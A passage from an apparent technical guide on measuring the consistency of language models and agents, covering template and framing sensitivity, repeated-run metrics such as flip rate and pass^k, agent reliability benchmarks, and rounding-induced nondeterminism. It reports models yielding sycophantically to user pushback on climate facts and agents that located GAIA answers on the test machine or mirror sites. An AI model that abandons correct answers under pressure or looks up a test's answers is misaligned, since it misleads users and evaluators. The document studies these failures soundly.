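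The judge can add variation too. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge made little difference for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

### How a stable average can hide flips

Suppose that switching from one template to another turns g wrong answers into right ones and l right answers into wrong ones, out of n questions. Then

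change in accuracy = (g − l) / n

share of questions whose correctness changed = (g + l) / n.

The last column of the table matters because accuracy does not change when g and l are equal, as in the earlier example of the model that scored 80% twice. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's standard deviation was only 0.005, but the correctness of its answer changed at least once for 7 of the 50 questions. Across all six benchmarks, correctness was the same under every template for 73% of questions, and the figure for GPQA was barely half.

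These figures come from a strict test, because asking each question with 12 templates gives the model many chances to change its answer. If each template had a 1% chance of producing a wrong answer to a question the model normally gets right, about 11% of such questions would get at least one wrong answer.

Another of their statistics, Fleiss' kappa, is closer to what a user would notice. It compares the agreement between templates with the agreement expected by chance. With an accuracy of 90%, two unrelated answers would differ in correctness 18% of the time, as in the earlier yes-or-no example. Kappa for ARC-Challenge was 0.77, so the actual disagreement was about 23% of that 18%. A user who switched once between two templates would therefore see correctness change on roughly 4% of questions. The human graders recorded only whether an answer was right, so this figure excludes changes from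 one wrong answer to another.

Hua and colleagues conclude from the human grading that templates have "minimal impact" on correctness. That is fair for the easier benchmarks but hard to accept for GPQA. Their templates also changed only the instructions and the answer format, not the questions, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when a user describes the same symptoms in other words. The stable averages are more useful to someone choosing between two models than to someone whose application depends on a single answer.

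### Stray words and insults

Shimgekar and colleagues tested a much smaller change by adding one word to the end of each of 900 questions from three benchmarks, which covered school science, arithmetic and general academic knowledge. The word was polite ("please"), random ("giraffe"), or insulting to one of three degrees, the last being strong profanity. The models had to answer with a single token, using greedy decoding. Accuracy was as follows, in per cent.

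| Model | No added word | Polite | Random | Strong profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 30.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 28.7 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0 | 24.8 | 19.5 | 22.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |

Shimgekar and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the added words become more toxic, but the table only weakly supports this. Random words lowered accuracy more than strong profanity did in six of the seven models, so how unexpected a word is seems to matter more than how rude it is. For LLaMA-3-8B, words like "please" lowered accuracy the most. In their regression, the link between toxicity and accuracy was statistically significant but tiny, with coefficients of −0.003 to −0.004 on a scale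 from 0 to 1.

They also express the losses as percentages of each model's starting accuracy, which makes weak models look especially fragile. For example, strong profanity lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 24.4% to 15.6%, which is a drop of about 9 percentage points but a relative loss of 36%.

The one-token limit probably explains much of the effect, because it forces a model to answer a multi-step arithmetic problem without writing out the steps. When the researchers let the models answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. People who use chat products nearly always get free-form answers, so an odd word at the end of a message should worry them less than the table suggests. The table is more relevant to software that asks a model for a bare label, such as "approve" or "refuse".

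Adding a random word can also change a question's meaning. "Giraffe" doesn't change the meaning of a question about compound interest, but after "Which animal has the longest neck?" it looks like a suggested answer.

### Why an equivalent wording can shift the output

Liu and Chu offer a mathematical account of why rewording has any effect. Inside a model, each layer turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, h. Take two prompts with the same meaning, represented by h₀ and h₁, and write π(y | h) for the probability of the correct next token y. If the two lists are close together, the difference in log probability is approximately the gradient, which measures how quickly the log probability changes with h, multiplied by the distance between them. This gives an upper limit:

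|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. If a model instead moved equivalent prompts closer together from layer to layer, the second factor would shrink and the wording would matter less. Liu and Chu trained an image classifier for comparison, and in it, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network.

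A high limit does not prove that the difference is large. The approximation is also reliable only for small distances, and 70 may not be small. Liu and Chu add more direct evidence. When they forced the two representations to be equal at a chosen layer, the measured sensitivity fell. All their models had at most 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the account may not apply to the largest models.

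As with rounding differences, a small shift in probability produces a flip only if the leading options were close to begin with.

### Changing the language

Translation is a harder test of consistency than paraphrase because every word changes. UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models on climate questions in 13 languages. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), average accuracy was 88.6% in English and similar in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but fell to 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili.

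If the questions were the same in every language, the accuracy gap between English and Swahili means that the model answered at least 10% of them correctly in English but incorrectly in Swahili. The true share is probably higher, because any questions it got right only in Swahili would narrow the gap. Before attributing the errors to the model, a tester needs a bilingual reviewer to rule out mistranslation, especially of technical terms.

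### Changing the framing

A reframed prompt presents the same choice from a different starting point. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study in which Seth Wynes and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo asked six chatbots about policy trade-offs. In one prompt, a political staffer is considering a rule that would stop wind turbines during bird migration and lose 1% of their emissions savings. The chatbot advises against the rule. In the paired prompt, the rule is already in force and the staffer is considering repealing it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

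The researchers wrote 24 scenarios by combining four topics, three user roles and two phrasings. They ran each scenario with the size of the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. That made 4,800 prompts per chatbot and 28,800 responses in total. The chatbots favoured going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

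ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a favourable answer were on average 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The overall percentages give a smaller odds ratio of about 4.5, calculated as (0.70/0.30) ÷ (0.34/0.66). The larger figure may come from comparing the two framings within each scenario, since pooling different scenarios usually moves an odds ratio closer to 1. By the overall percentages, the chatbots favoured existing plans about twice as often, not 7.5 times as often.

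Varying the size of the trade-off is much more informative than testing a single pair of prompts. Advice should change at some point as the downside rises from 1% to 100%. Assuming each chatbot switched only once per scenario, the framing moved the average switching point from a downside of about 34% to about 70%.

The different answers are inconsistent only if the two versions ask the same question. Repealing a policy can have costs, for instance for a wind farm that has already installed bird-detection equipment, and an existing policy may have survived an earlier review. A tester who wants the answers to match should state in both versions that switching costs nothing and that nobody has reviewed the matter before. Without those statements, some preference for the existing policy may be reasonable, although it is hard to see how either reason could justify a gap this large.

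A chatbot that says "no" both to "Should we adopt this?" and to "Should we repeal this?", whatever the policy, may favour the status quo, or it may simply tend to answer "no". The second explanation is plausible because PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models' advice on moral dilemmas shifted with the yes-or-no form of the question, an effect that people did not show. A tester can separate the two explanations by also asking "Should we keep this?". A chatbot that favours the status quo should say "yes", while one that tends to answer "no" should say "no" again.

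In less controlled tests by the Waterloo researchers, advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the effect. A framing test on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence about another kind.

### When the user disagrees

A tester can check for sycophancy by objecting to a model's correct answer. In the UNESCO and University College London study, researchers did this with 15 models. They first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, and finally presented fabricated evidence. Every model gave up some correct answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

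Global Issues adds that roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. This figure excludes answers that never changed. If 33 out of 100 correct answers changed, for example, about 26 would have changed at the first disagreement, and 67 would have stayed the same through all three steps.

The three steps test slightly different things. Bare disagreement contains no evidence, so a model that gives in to it is clearly sycophantic. A claim to be a climate scientist is weak evidence, and a fabricated study looks like strong evidence to a model that cannot look it up. A model that yields to the fabricated study has been deceived, a different fault that may need a different remedy. Most of the changes came at the first step, so sycophancy seems to be the larger problem here.

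The results do not show which models are most affected. Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the report names only two of the 15 models, as examples, and gives no individual results. In December 2026, Illingworth ran a small test of current products, using the same three kinds of pressure in 27 conversations about three false climate claims. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all kept to their answers at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by saying that the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying this in five of its nine conversations, four times after the user claimed to be a climate scientist.

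Nine conversations per product are too few for a reliable rate, and no longer calling a claim false is a smaller change than endorsing it. Still, no product changed its answer at the first objection, in sharp contrast to the larger study. The results may differ because the studies used different models or different claims. A model will probably abandon a correct answer less readily when the fact is well known than when it is obscure.

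Such a test would be more informative if it also included a neutral request, such as "Please check your answer", to measure how often a model changes its answer without any hint of what the user believes. For the same reason, the tester should also object to some wrong answers. If a model says that a 20% discount on £50 leaves £45 to pay and the user replies that it should be £40, the model should change its answer.

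## Scoring consistency over repeated runs

A tester who runs one case ten times needs a score for how well the ten answers match. Researchers use several such scores, and two of the most common can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of runs in which the two answers match, and the flip rate is the share in which they differ. Suppose a benefits system decides one application ten times and produces seven approvals, two refusals and one referral to an officer. Ten runs make 45 pairs. The approvals match each other in 21 pairs and the refusals in one, so agreement is 22/45, or 49%, and the flip rate is 51%. A tester who instead counted the runs that differed from the most common answer would report a flip rate of 30%, so a flip rate means little unless the tester says which answers were compared.

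Many tests record only whether each run succeeded, so two different wrong answers count as a match. If a system succeeds at a task with probability p, two independent runs score differently with probability 2p(1 − p).

Two further measures look at k runs together. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For one task,

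pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

and the score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. In practice p is unknown. If c of n runs succeeded, *τ-bench* estimates pass^k as the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. A task with four successes in five runs has ten pairs, six of them fully successful, so pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, and this shortcut is too generous on average.

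*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the probability of success on a task. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), outcome consistency equals 1 minus twice the flip rate.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

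On a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, System A always solves the same 70 and fails the other 30, while System B solves each task 70% of the time.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 42% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |
| pass^5 | 70% | 17% |
| pass@5 | 70% | 99.8% |

System B is better if its results are easy to check, since five attempts will almost always include a success. Without such a check, system A is much easier to work with, because its users can learn which 30 tasks to do themselves, while any of system B's answers may be wrong.

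Outcome consistency gives a system the top score of 1 on a task it always fails. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 18 tasks of one type on all three attempts, so it would score 1 on them. *SEATauBench* (2026) avoids this by dividing pass^k by accuracy. With k = 3, system A gets 1 and system B gets 0.49. But this ratio depends heavily on accuracy. A system that solves each task 90% of the time gets 0.81 and one that solves each task 10% of the time gets 0.01, although both have a flip rate of 18%.

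A simple way to measure consistency is to count the tasks an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does. *AgentLens* (2026) did this for a coding agent based on GLM-5.1. Over five runs of 32 cases, 15 cases always passed, one always failed and 16 varied. But the agent's overall score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a 100-point scale.

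### Why a few runs overstate consistency

The formula for outcome consistency uses the true success rate p, but a tester has only the observed rate p̂ from K runs. This makes the score too high on average. The expected value of any squared quantity is its mean squared plus its variance. The quantity 2p̂ − 1 has mean 2p − 1 and variance 4p(1 − p)/K, so

E[(2p̂ − 1)²] = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

Using too few runs inflates the scores of inconsistent systems most. With five runs, system B scores about 0.16 + 0.84/5 = 0.33 instead of 0.16, and a system that tosses a coin on every task scores 0.2 instead of 0. System A still scores 1 because its results never vary.

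The correction is simple. Since 4p(1 − p) equals 1 minus the true score, a tester can solve for the true score:

corrected score = (K × observed score − 1) / (K − 1).

For system B, this gives (5 × 0.328 − 1)/4 = 0.16. Counting disagreeing pairs of runs gives the same result, because the pairwise flip rate does not have this error.

Rabanser and colleagues' preprint used a formula that scored consistency too low. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, it gave a score of 0 to every task whose runs were not unanimous, so four successes in five counted as no better than an even split. Four readers pointed out the mistake. The published version uses (2p̂ − 1)² without the correction above, because the score is meant to describe the runs the researchers observed. That is a legitimate choice, but the uncorrected score is too high as an estimate of consistency in future runs, which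 is what someone deciding whether to use a system wants to know.

Accuracy has no such upward error, but it still varies from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs and found that the same system's success rate on a single pass through the test varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at temperature 0. A three-point gain between two single passes may therefore be noise. Averaging scores over repeated runs reduces this noise, and the first few runs help most. In *Business Arena* (2026), where models run businesses in a simulated marketplace, 35% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same model. The reliability of a model's average score, on a scale where 1 means no run-to-run noise, was 0.893 for five runs and 0.944 for ten.

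### Separating run noise from the effect of wording

To separate the two, a tester has to repeat every wording, and not only the original. Suppose a system approves an application with probability p₁ under one wording and p₂ under another. Two runs with the same wording disagree, on average over the two wordings, with probability

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂).

Two runs with different wordings disagree with probability

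p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁).

If a question has two possible answers, and a model gives one of them with probability p₁ under one wording and p₂ under another, the part of the disagreement due to wording is exactly (p₁ − p₂)². This is the disagreement rate between runs with different wordings minus the average rate between runs with the same wording. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, runs with different wordings disagree 50% of the time and runs with the same wording disagree 34% of the time on average, so only 16 percentage points come from the rewording.

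This calculation needs at least two runs of each wording, and more runs make the result less noisy. With 25 runs per case, a tester learns much more from five wordings run five times each than from 25 wordings run once each.

The same design can isolate how much an LLM judge contributes to the variation in scores. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated whole agent runs three times, then had the judge grade one fixed set of recorded runs three times. For Kimi 2.6, the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.70 percentage points across the full repeats and 0.79 across the regradings. Regrading alone should not vary more than repeating everything, so the higher figure for regrading probably reflects the imprecision of estimating a standard deviation from three values. Still, the judge may well have caused much of the variation.

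### Why variants of one case are not independent evidence

A test with 20 cases and five wordings of each produces 100 answers. If the wording never matters, those answers contain no more information about the system's accuracy than 20 would. In general, if each case has m answers and the correlation between answers to the same case is r, then n answers are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.8, 100 answers are worth about 24.

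Repeated runs of one task tend to give similar results, so treating them as independent makes a score look more precise than it is. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of the 10,140 runs. The standard error would have been about 0.5 percentage points if the runs had been independent, but Li and colleagues report 1.9 because they used a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. The software draws 507 tasks at random, allowing repeats, keeps all 20 runs of each, and recalculates the average. The spread of the averages over many such draws gives the standard error. The 10,140 runs therefore gave about as much precision as 610 independent runs. If a test includes several wordings of one case, the resampling should keep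 those together too.

Only new tasks improve the accuracy estimate for system A, whereas for system B a repeat improves it as much as a new task does. A tester who doesn't yet know which kind of system they are testing needs both repeats and new tasks.

Comparisons between systems should also be made task by task. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, compares its systems by the difference on each question, which removes the variation caused by some questions being harder. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose status changed. Suppose that with a new prompt, 12 tasks start succeeding in every run and 4 others stop doing so. If the prompt had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not strong.

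### Fifteen models in two years

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They tested the models on GAIA and the airline tasks from τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the airline tasks, an agent has to leave a booking database in the correct state. The team kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

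Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so most of the remaining variation in those models came from server arithmetic. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In separate runs, they made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

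The table shows GAIA results for seven of the models. The accuracy, outcome consistency and prompt robustness come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The flip rate is calculated using the correction for five runs. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is the accuracy minus half the flip rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Flip rate | Both of two runs succeed | Prompt robustness |
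|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 10% | 74% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 11% | 71% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 25% | 50% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 17% | 44% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 17% | 38% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 26% | 20% | 0.73 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 10% | 8% | 0.66 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy improved greatly. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results). Averaged over both benchmarks, this score rose from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.85 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while accuracy rose from 17% to 80%.

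How the score is built partly explains this contrast. Claude 3 Haiku is as consistent on GAIA as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but mostly because it consistently fails. Many models also score close to 1 for coping with failed tools and changed formats, which leaves newer models little room to improve. The newer models are much better at doing the same task correctly twice, at 74% against 8%.

The narrower conclusion that higher accuracy does not reliably bring fewer flips holds up well. GPT-5.5 is ten percentage points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet its results flip more often. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right would be reliable, but argue that no current model is close to that on realistic tasks.

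The Princeton researchers add that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. This fits GPT-5.5's consistency score of 0.60, close to GPT-5.2's 0.58. But its overall reliability score rose from 0.72 to 0.79, so the researchers may have been comparing it with the version of GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, which they tested separately.

The customer-service tasks gave steadier results. GPT-5.5 solved 79.5% of them with an outcome consistency of 0.83 (Princeton, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*), and GPT-5.2 solved 60.3% with an outcome consistency of 0.80 (Princeton, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier in a closed system with a fixed set of tools than on the open web. With only 26 tasks, the standard error of GPT-5.5's accuracy is about 7 percentage points, so small differences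 between models on this benchmark mean little.

They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Part of the reason may also be that smaller models consistently fail some tasks.

### Actions and cost

An agent can reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues measure how similar two runs' routes are in two ways. The first measure compares how often each type of action occurs. The second compares the order of the actions. It takes the smallest number of insertions, deletions or replacements that would turn one sequence into the other, divides it by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. The runs "search, read, book" and "read, search, book" score 1 on the first measure but 0.33 on the second, because two of the three positions need replacing.

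Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in the mix of actions and 0.53 for consistency in their order. On τ-bench, the scores were 0.88 and 0.82. Varying the order is harmless in many tasks, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit, and it matters when one step should come before another, such as checking a customer's identity before opening the account.

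The consistency score for resource use is exp(−x), where x is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean across resources such as money and time. Suppose the only resource is money, and four runs cost 10 cents each and a fifth costs 60. The mean and the standard deviation are both 20 cents, so x is 1 and the score is exp(−1), or 0.37. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for resource use on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA.

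*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a paper on clinical agents, argues that agreement rates describe a number or a piece of text, not the details of an action. They can miss a medical order that the agent sent to the wrong destination or never issued. A hospital would need to compare the contents and destination of each order across runs.

### What the prompt robustness scores measure

Prompt robustness is the accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. It varied much more between models than resistance to technical faults did. On GAIA, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.91 for the models in the table. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 and GPT-5.2 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues think paraphrases do more damage on GAIA because a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

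Like other comparisons of average accuracy, this ratio misses changes from right to wrong that are offset by changes from wrong to right. Claude 3 Haiku also scored 1.00 while solving only a fifth of the tasks, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The ratio may also exaggerate inconsistency if some of the lost accuracy comes from paraphrases that changed the task. The automatic filter removed formatting remnants and very short texts, but it would not catch such paraphrases.

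Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and they ran each one with a single scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools. Other researchers could reasonably choose different measures or weights. They set the temperature to zero, which may make the agents look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy. They used an LLM judge to assess safety and left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare but serious harm. While preparing the final version, they found that agents could sometimes find GAIA's answers, for example in a file on the test machine or on websites hosting copies, and they blocked access to these sources.

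### Results for later models

The Princeton study includes no models newer than May 2026. Several groups have since run newer models repeatedly, but on different tasks, so the rows below can be compared only within a benchmark. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) covers auditing, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) covers everyday computer use.

| Benchmark | Model | Runs | Average success | All runs succeed | At least one succeeds |
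|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% | 87% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 66% | 31% | 82% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 44% | 18% | 64% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 13% | 76% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | not stated |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | 89.4% |
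| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 87.2% | 84% | 88% |

Claude Opus 5.5 has almost the same accuracy as the two invented systems. Over eight runs, system A would succeed every time on 70% of tasks and system B on 6%, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 44%. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have equal accuracy on the audit tasks, but Sol's consistency is closer to system A's and Astra's is closer to system B's. GLM-5.2, an open model, has an accuracy of only 29% but solved 16% of the tasks in all eight runs, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra did.

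GPT-6 Astra was very consistent on computer use. It solved 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, a flip rate of 1.6%. Its flip rate on the audit tasks was about 30%. Consistency therefore depends on both the model and the kind of task, and a flip rate measured on one kind of task is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

Newer models sometimes succeed more consistently across repeated runs. In the video-game tasks of *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 10 of 29 tasks (34.5%) in all three attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1 (3.4%). With so few tasks, the size of the gap is very uncertain. Models with strong results still fail on some runs. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 17 engineering simulation tasks, and one version of the agent had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts but a 77.1% chance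 of succeeding in all three.

An agent's closing message is a poor basis for any of these counts, because Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records.

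## Finding out whether sampling, arithmetic or wording causes the change

A flip rate measures how often an answer changes, not why it changes, and each cause needs its own remedy. If random sampling causes the flips, a fixed seed can make the runs repeatable. If rounding in the server's arithmetic causes them, a seed is not enough, and the operator needs different software or a more precise number format. Neither remedy helps if the answer changes because one doctor writes "dyspnea" and another writes "shortness of breath". A tester can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time and holding the rest constant.

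### The order of the tests

The tester should first keep the model version and the prompt the same across runs. Providers often later point a model's general name at a newer version, so requesting a dated version is safer where one exists. The prompt includes everything the software adds to the user's text, such as the current date, search results or tool descriptions. The tester can log the full text sent to the model to check whether any of it changed.

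The next step is to set the temperature to zero and run every test with the same type and number of GPUs (the processors that run most models), number format, and batch size (the number of requests the server processes together). Joshi and colleagues point out that driver versions and library updates can also change the arithmetic.

The tester then submits the same input again without changing anything. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) calls this an identity control, and it produced no token changes in any of the paper's valid runs. Next, the tester makes the following changes one at a time, restoring the original setup each time.

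| What the tester changes | What a different answer implies | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Something still varies, such as a date in the prompt | Find it before continuing |
| Batch size | The arithmetic depends on how busy the server is | Batch-invariant software |
| GPU type, number of GPUs or number format | The arithmetic depends on the machine | Keep the machine fixed, or use higher precision |
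| Temperature above zero, with several seeds | Sampling sometimes picks another answer | A recorded seed, or a vote among runs or a committee of models |
| Wording | The model responds to the wording itself | Clearer prompts or further training |

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes only the random draws, not the probabilities used to make them. A seed therefore cannot replace batch-invariant software.

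### How rounding changes a token

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. The computer keeps about 16 digits, so adding 0.1 to such a large number leaves it unchanged, and subtracting the large number then gives 0. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. Smaller losses are common. For example, a format with three digits would store 1,230 + 23.4 as 1,250.

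A language model adds up thousands of products to compute each of its internal numbers. A popular explanation for varying output is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for the calculations that generate text. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. It traces the variation to batch size instead:

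1. The number of people using a server changes from moment to moment, so the server processes a given request alongside more or fewer others.
2. The program that performs a calculation on the GPU, called a kernel, divides the work in a way that suits the batch size. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split one sum between several cores and add up their partial totals.
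3. This changes the order of the additions, and rounding produces slightly different logits.
4. If the two leading tokens are almost tied, greedy decoding may then pick the other one.

A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on the size of the batch. Ordinary matrix multiplication is not batch-invariant. In one demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The difference is so large because the example adds thousands of large positive and negative products that nearly cancel. In a working model, the differences are usually tiny.

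The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. For most operations, the kernel can always divide the work in the same way, although this sometimes leaves some cores idle. The exception is attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, because it is very slow on long texts unless several cores share the work. Thinking Machines Lab therefore fixes the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces. For example, it always splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the order of the additions stays the same.

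With these kernels, the 1,000 identical requests about Richard Feynman all produced the same text, where previously they had produced 80 different ones. However, the kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel, which was still 62% longer than normal.

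### How often rounding matters

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often batching changes a token in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They compared 32,640 token choices made when the input was run alone with those made when it was run in a batch of 32. Of these, 62 (0.19%) changed. In all 62, the two highest logits had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of 4.3% of all the choices.

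Rare token changes add up over a whole answer. In a later test on 256 maths questions with a fine-tuned version of the model, about 0.65% of token choices changed, and the average answer had 119 tokens. If the changes were independent, the chance of at least one in an answer would be

1 − (1 − 0.0065)¹¹⁹ ≈ 54%.

The measured share was 53.8%, counting every difference in the text.

Testers who use only one text length or batch size can easily miss the effect and wrongly conclude that the server has no problem. With texts of 512 tokens, batching did not change the gap between the leading logits at any batch size tested. With 384 tokens, it changed about 54% of the gaps in batches of 8 or 16 and none in batches of 32.

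Rounding matters more for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They used greedy decoding and started with BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

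The largest effect was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. The accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups, or nearly three problems, compared with 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Longer outputs give rounding more chances to change a token, and the reasoning models' leading tokens were often close in probability. At one point where two answers diverged, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, while on another "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

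Most differences did not affect the score on an easier test. On 500 maths problems, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers diverged at some point when the setup changed, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one percentage point.

Yuan and colleagues also compared setups at a temperature of 0.7. They attribute most of the variation to limited precision, which is doubtful because sampling alone would produce a similar amount. With 30 problems and an average p(1 − p) of 0.12, where p is the chance of solving a problem, sampling would give a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points for averages over 16 runs and 0.8 for averages over 64. In BF16, the two reasoning models had standard deviations of 1.5 to 1.7 points over 16 runs and 0.4 to 0.9 over 64. In the 64-run test, the DeepSeek-Qwen model varied more at high precision than in BF16.

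### Higher precision and other fixes

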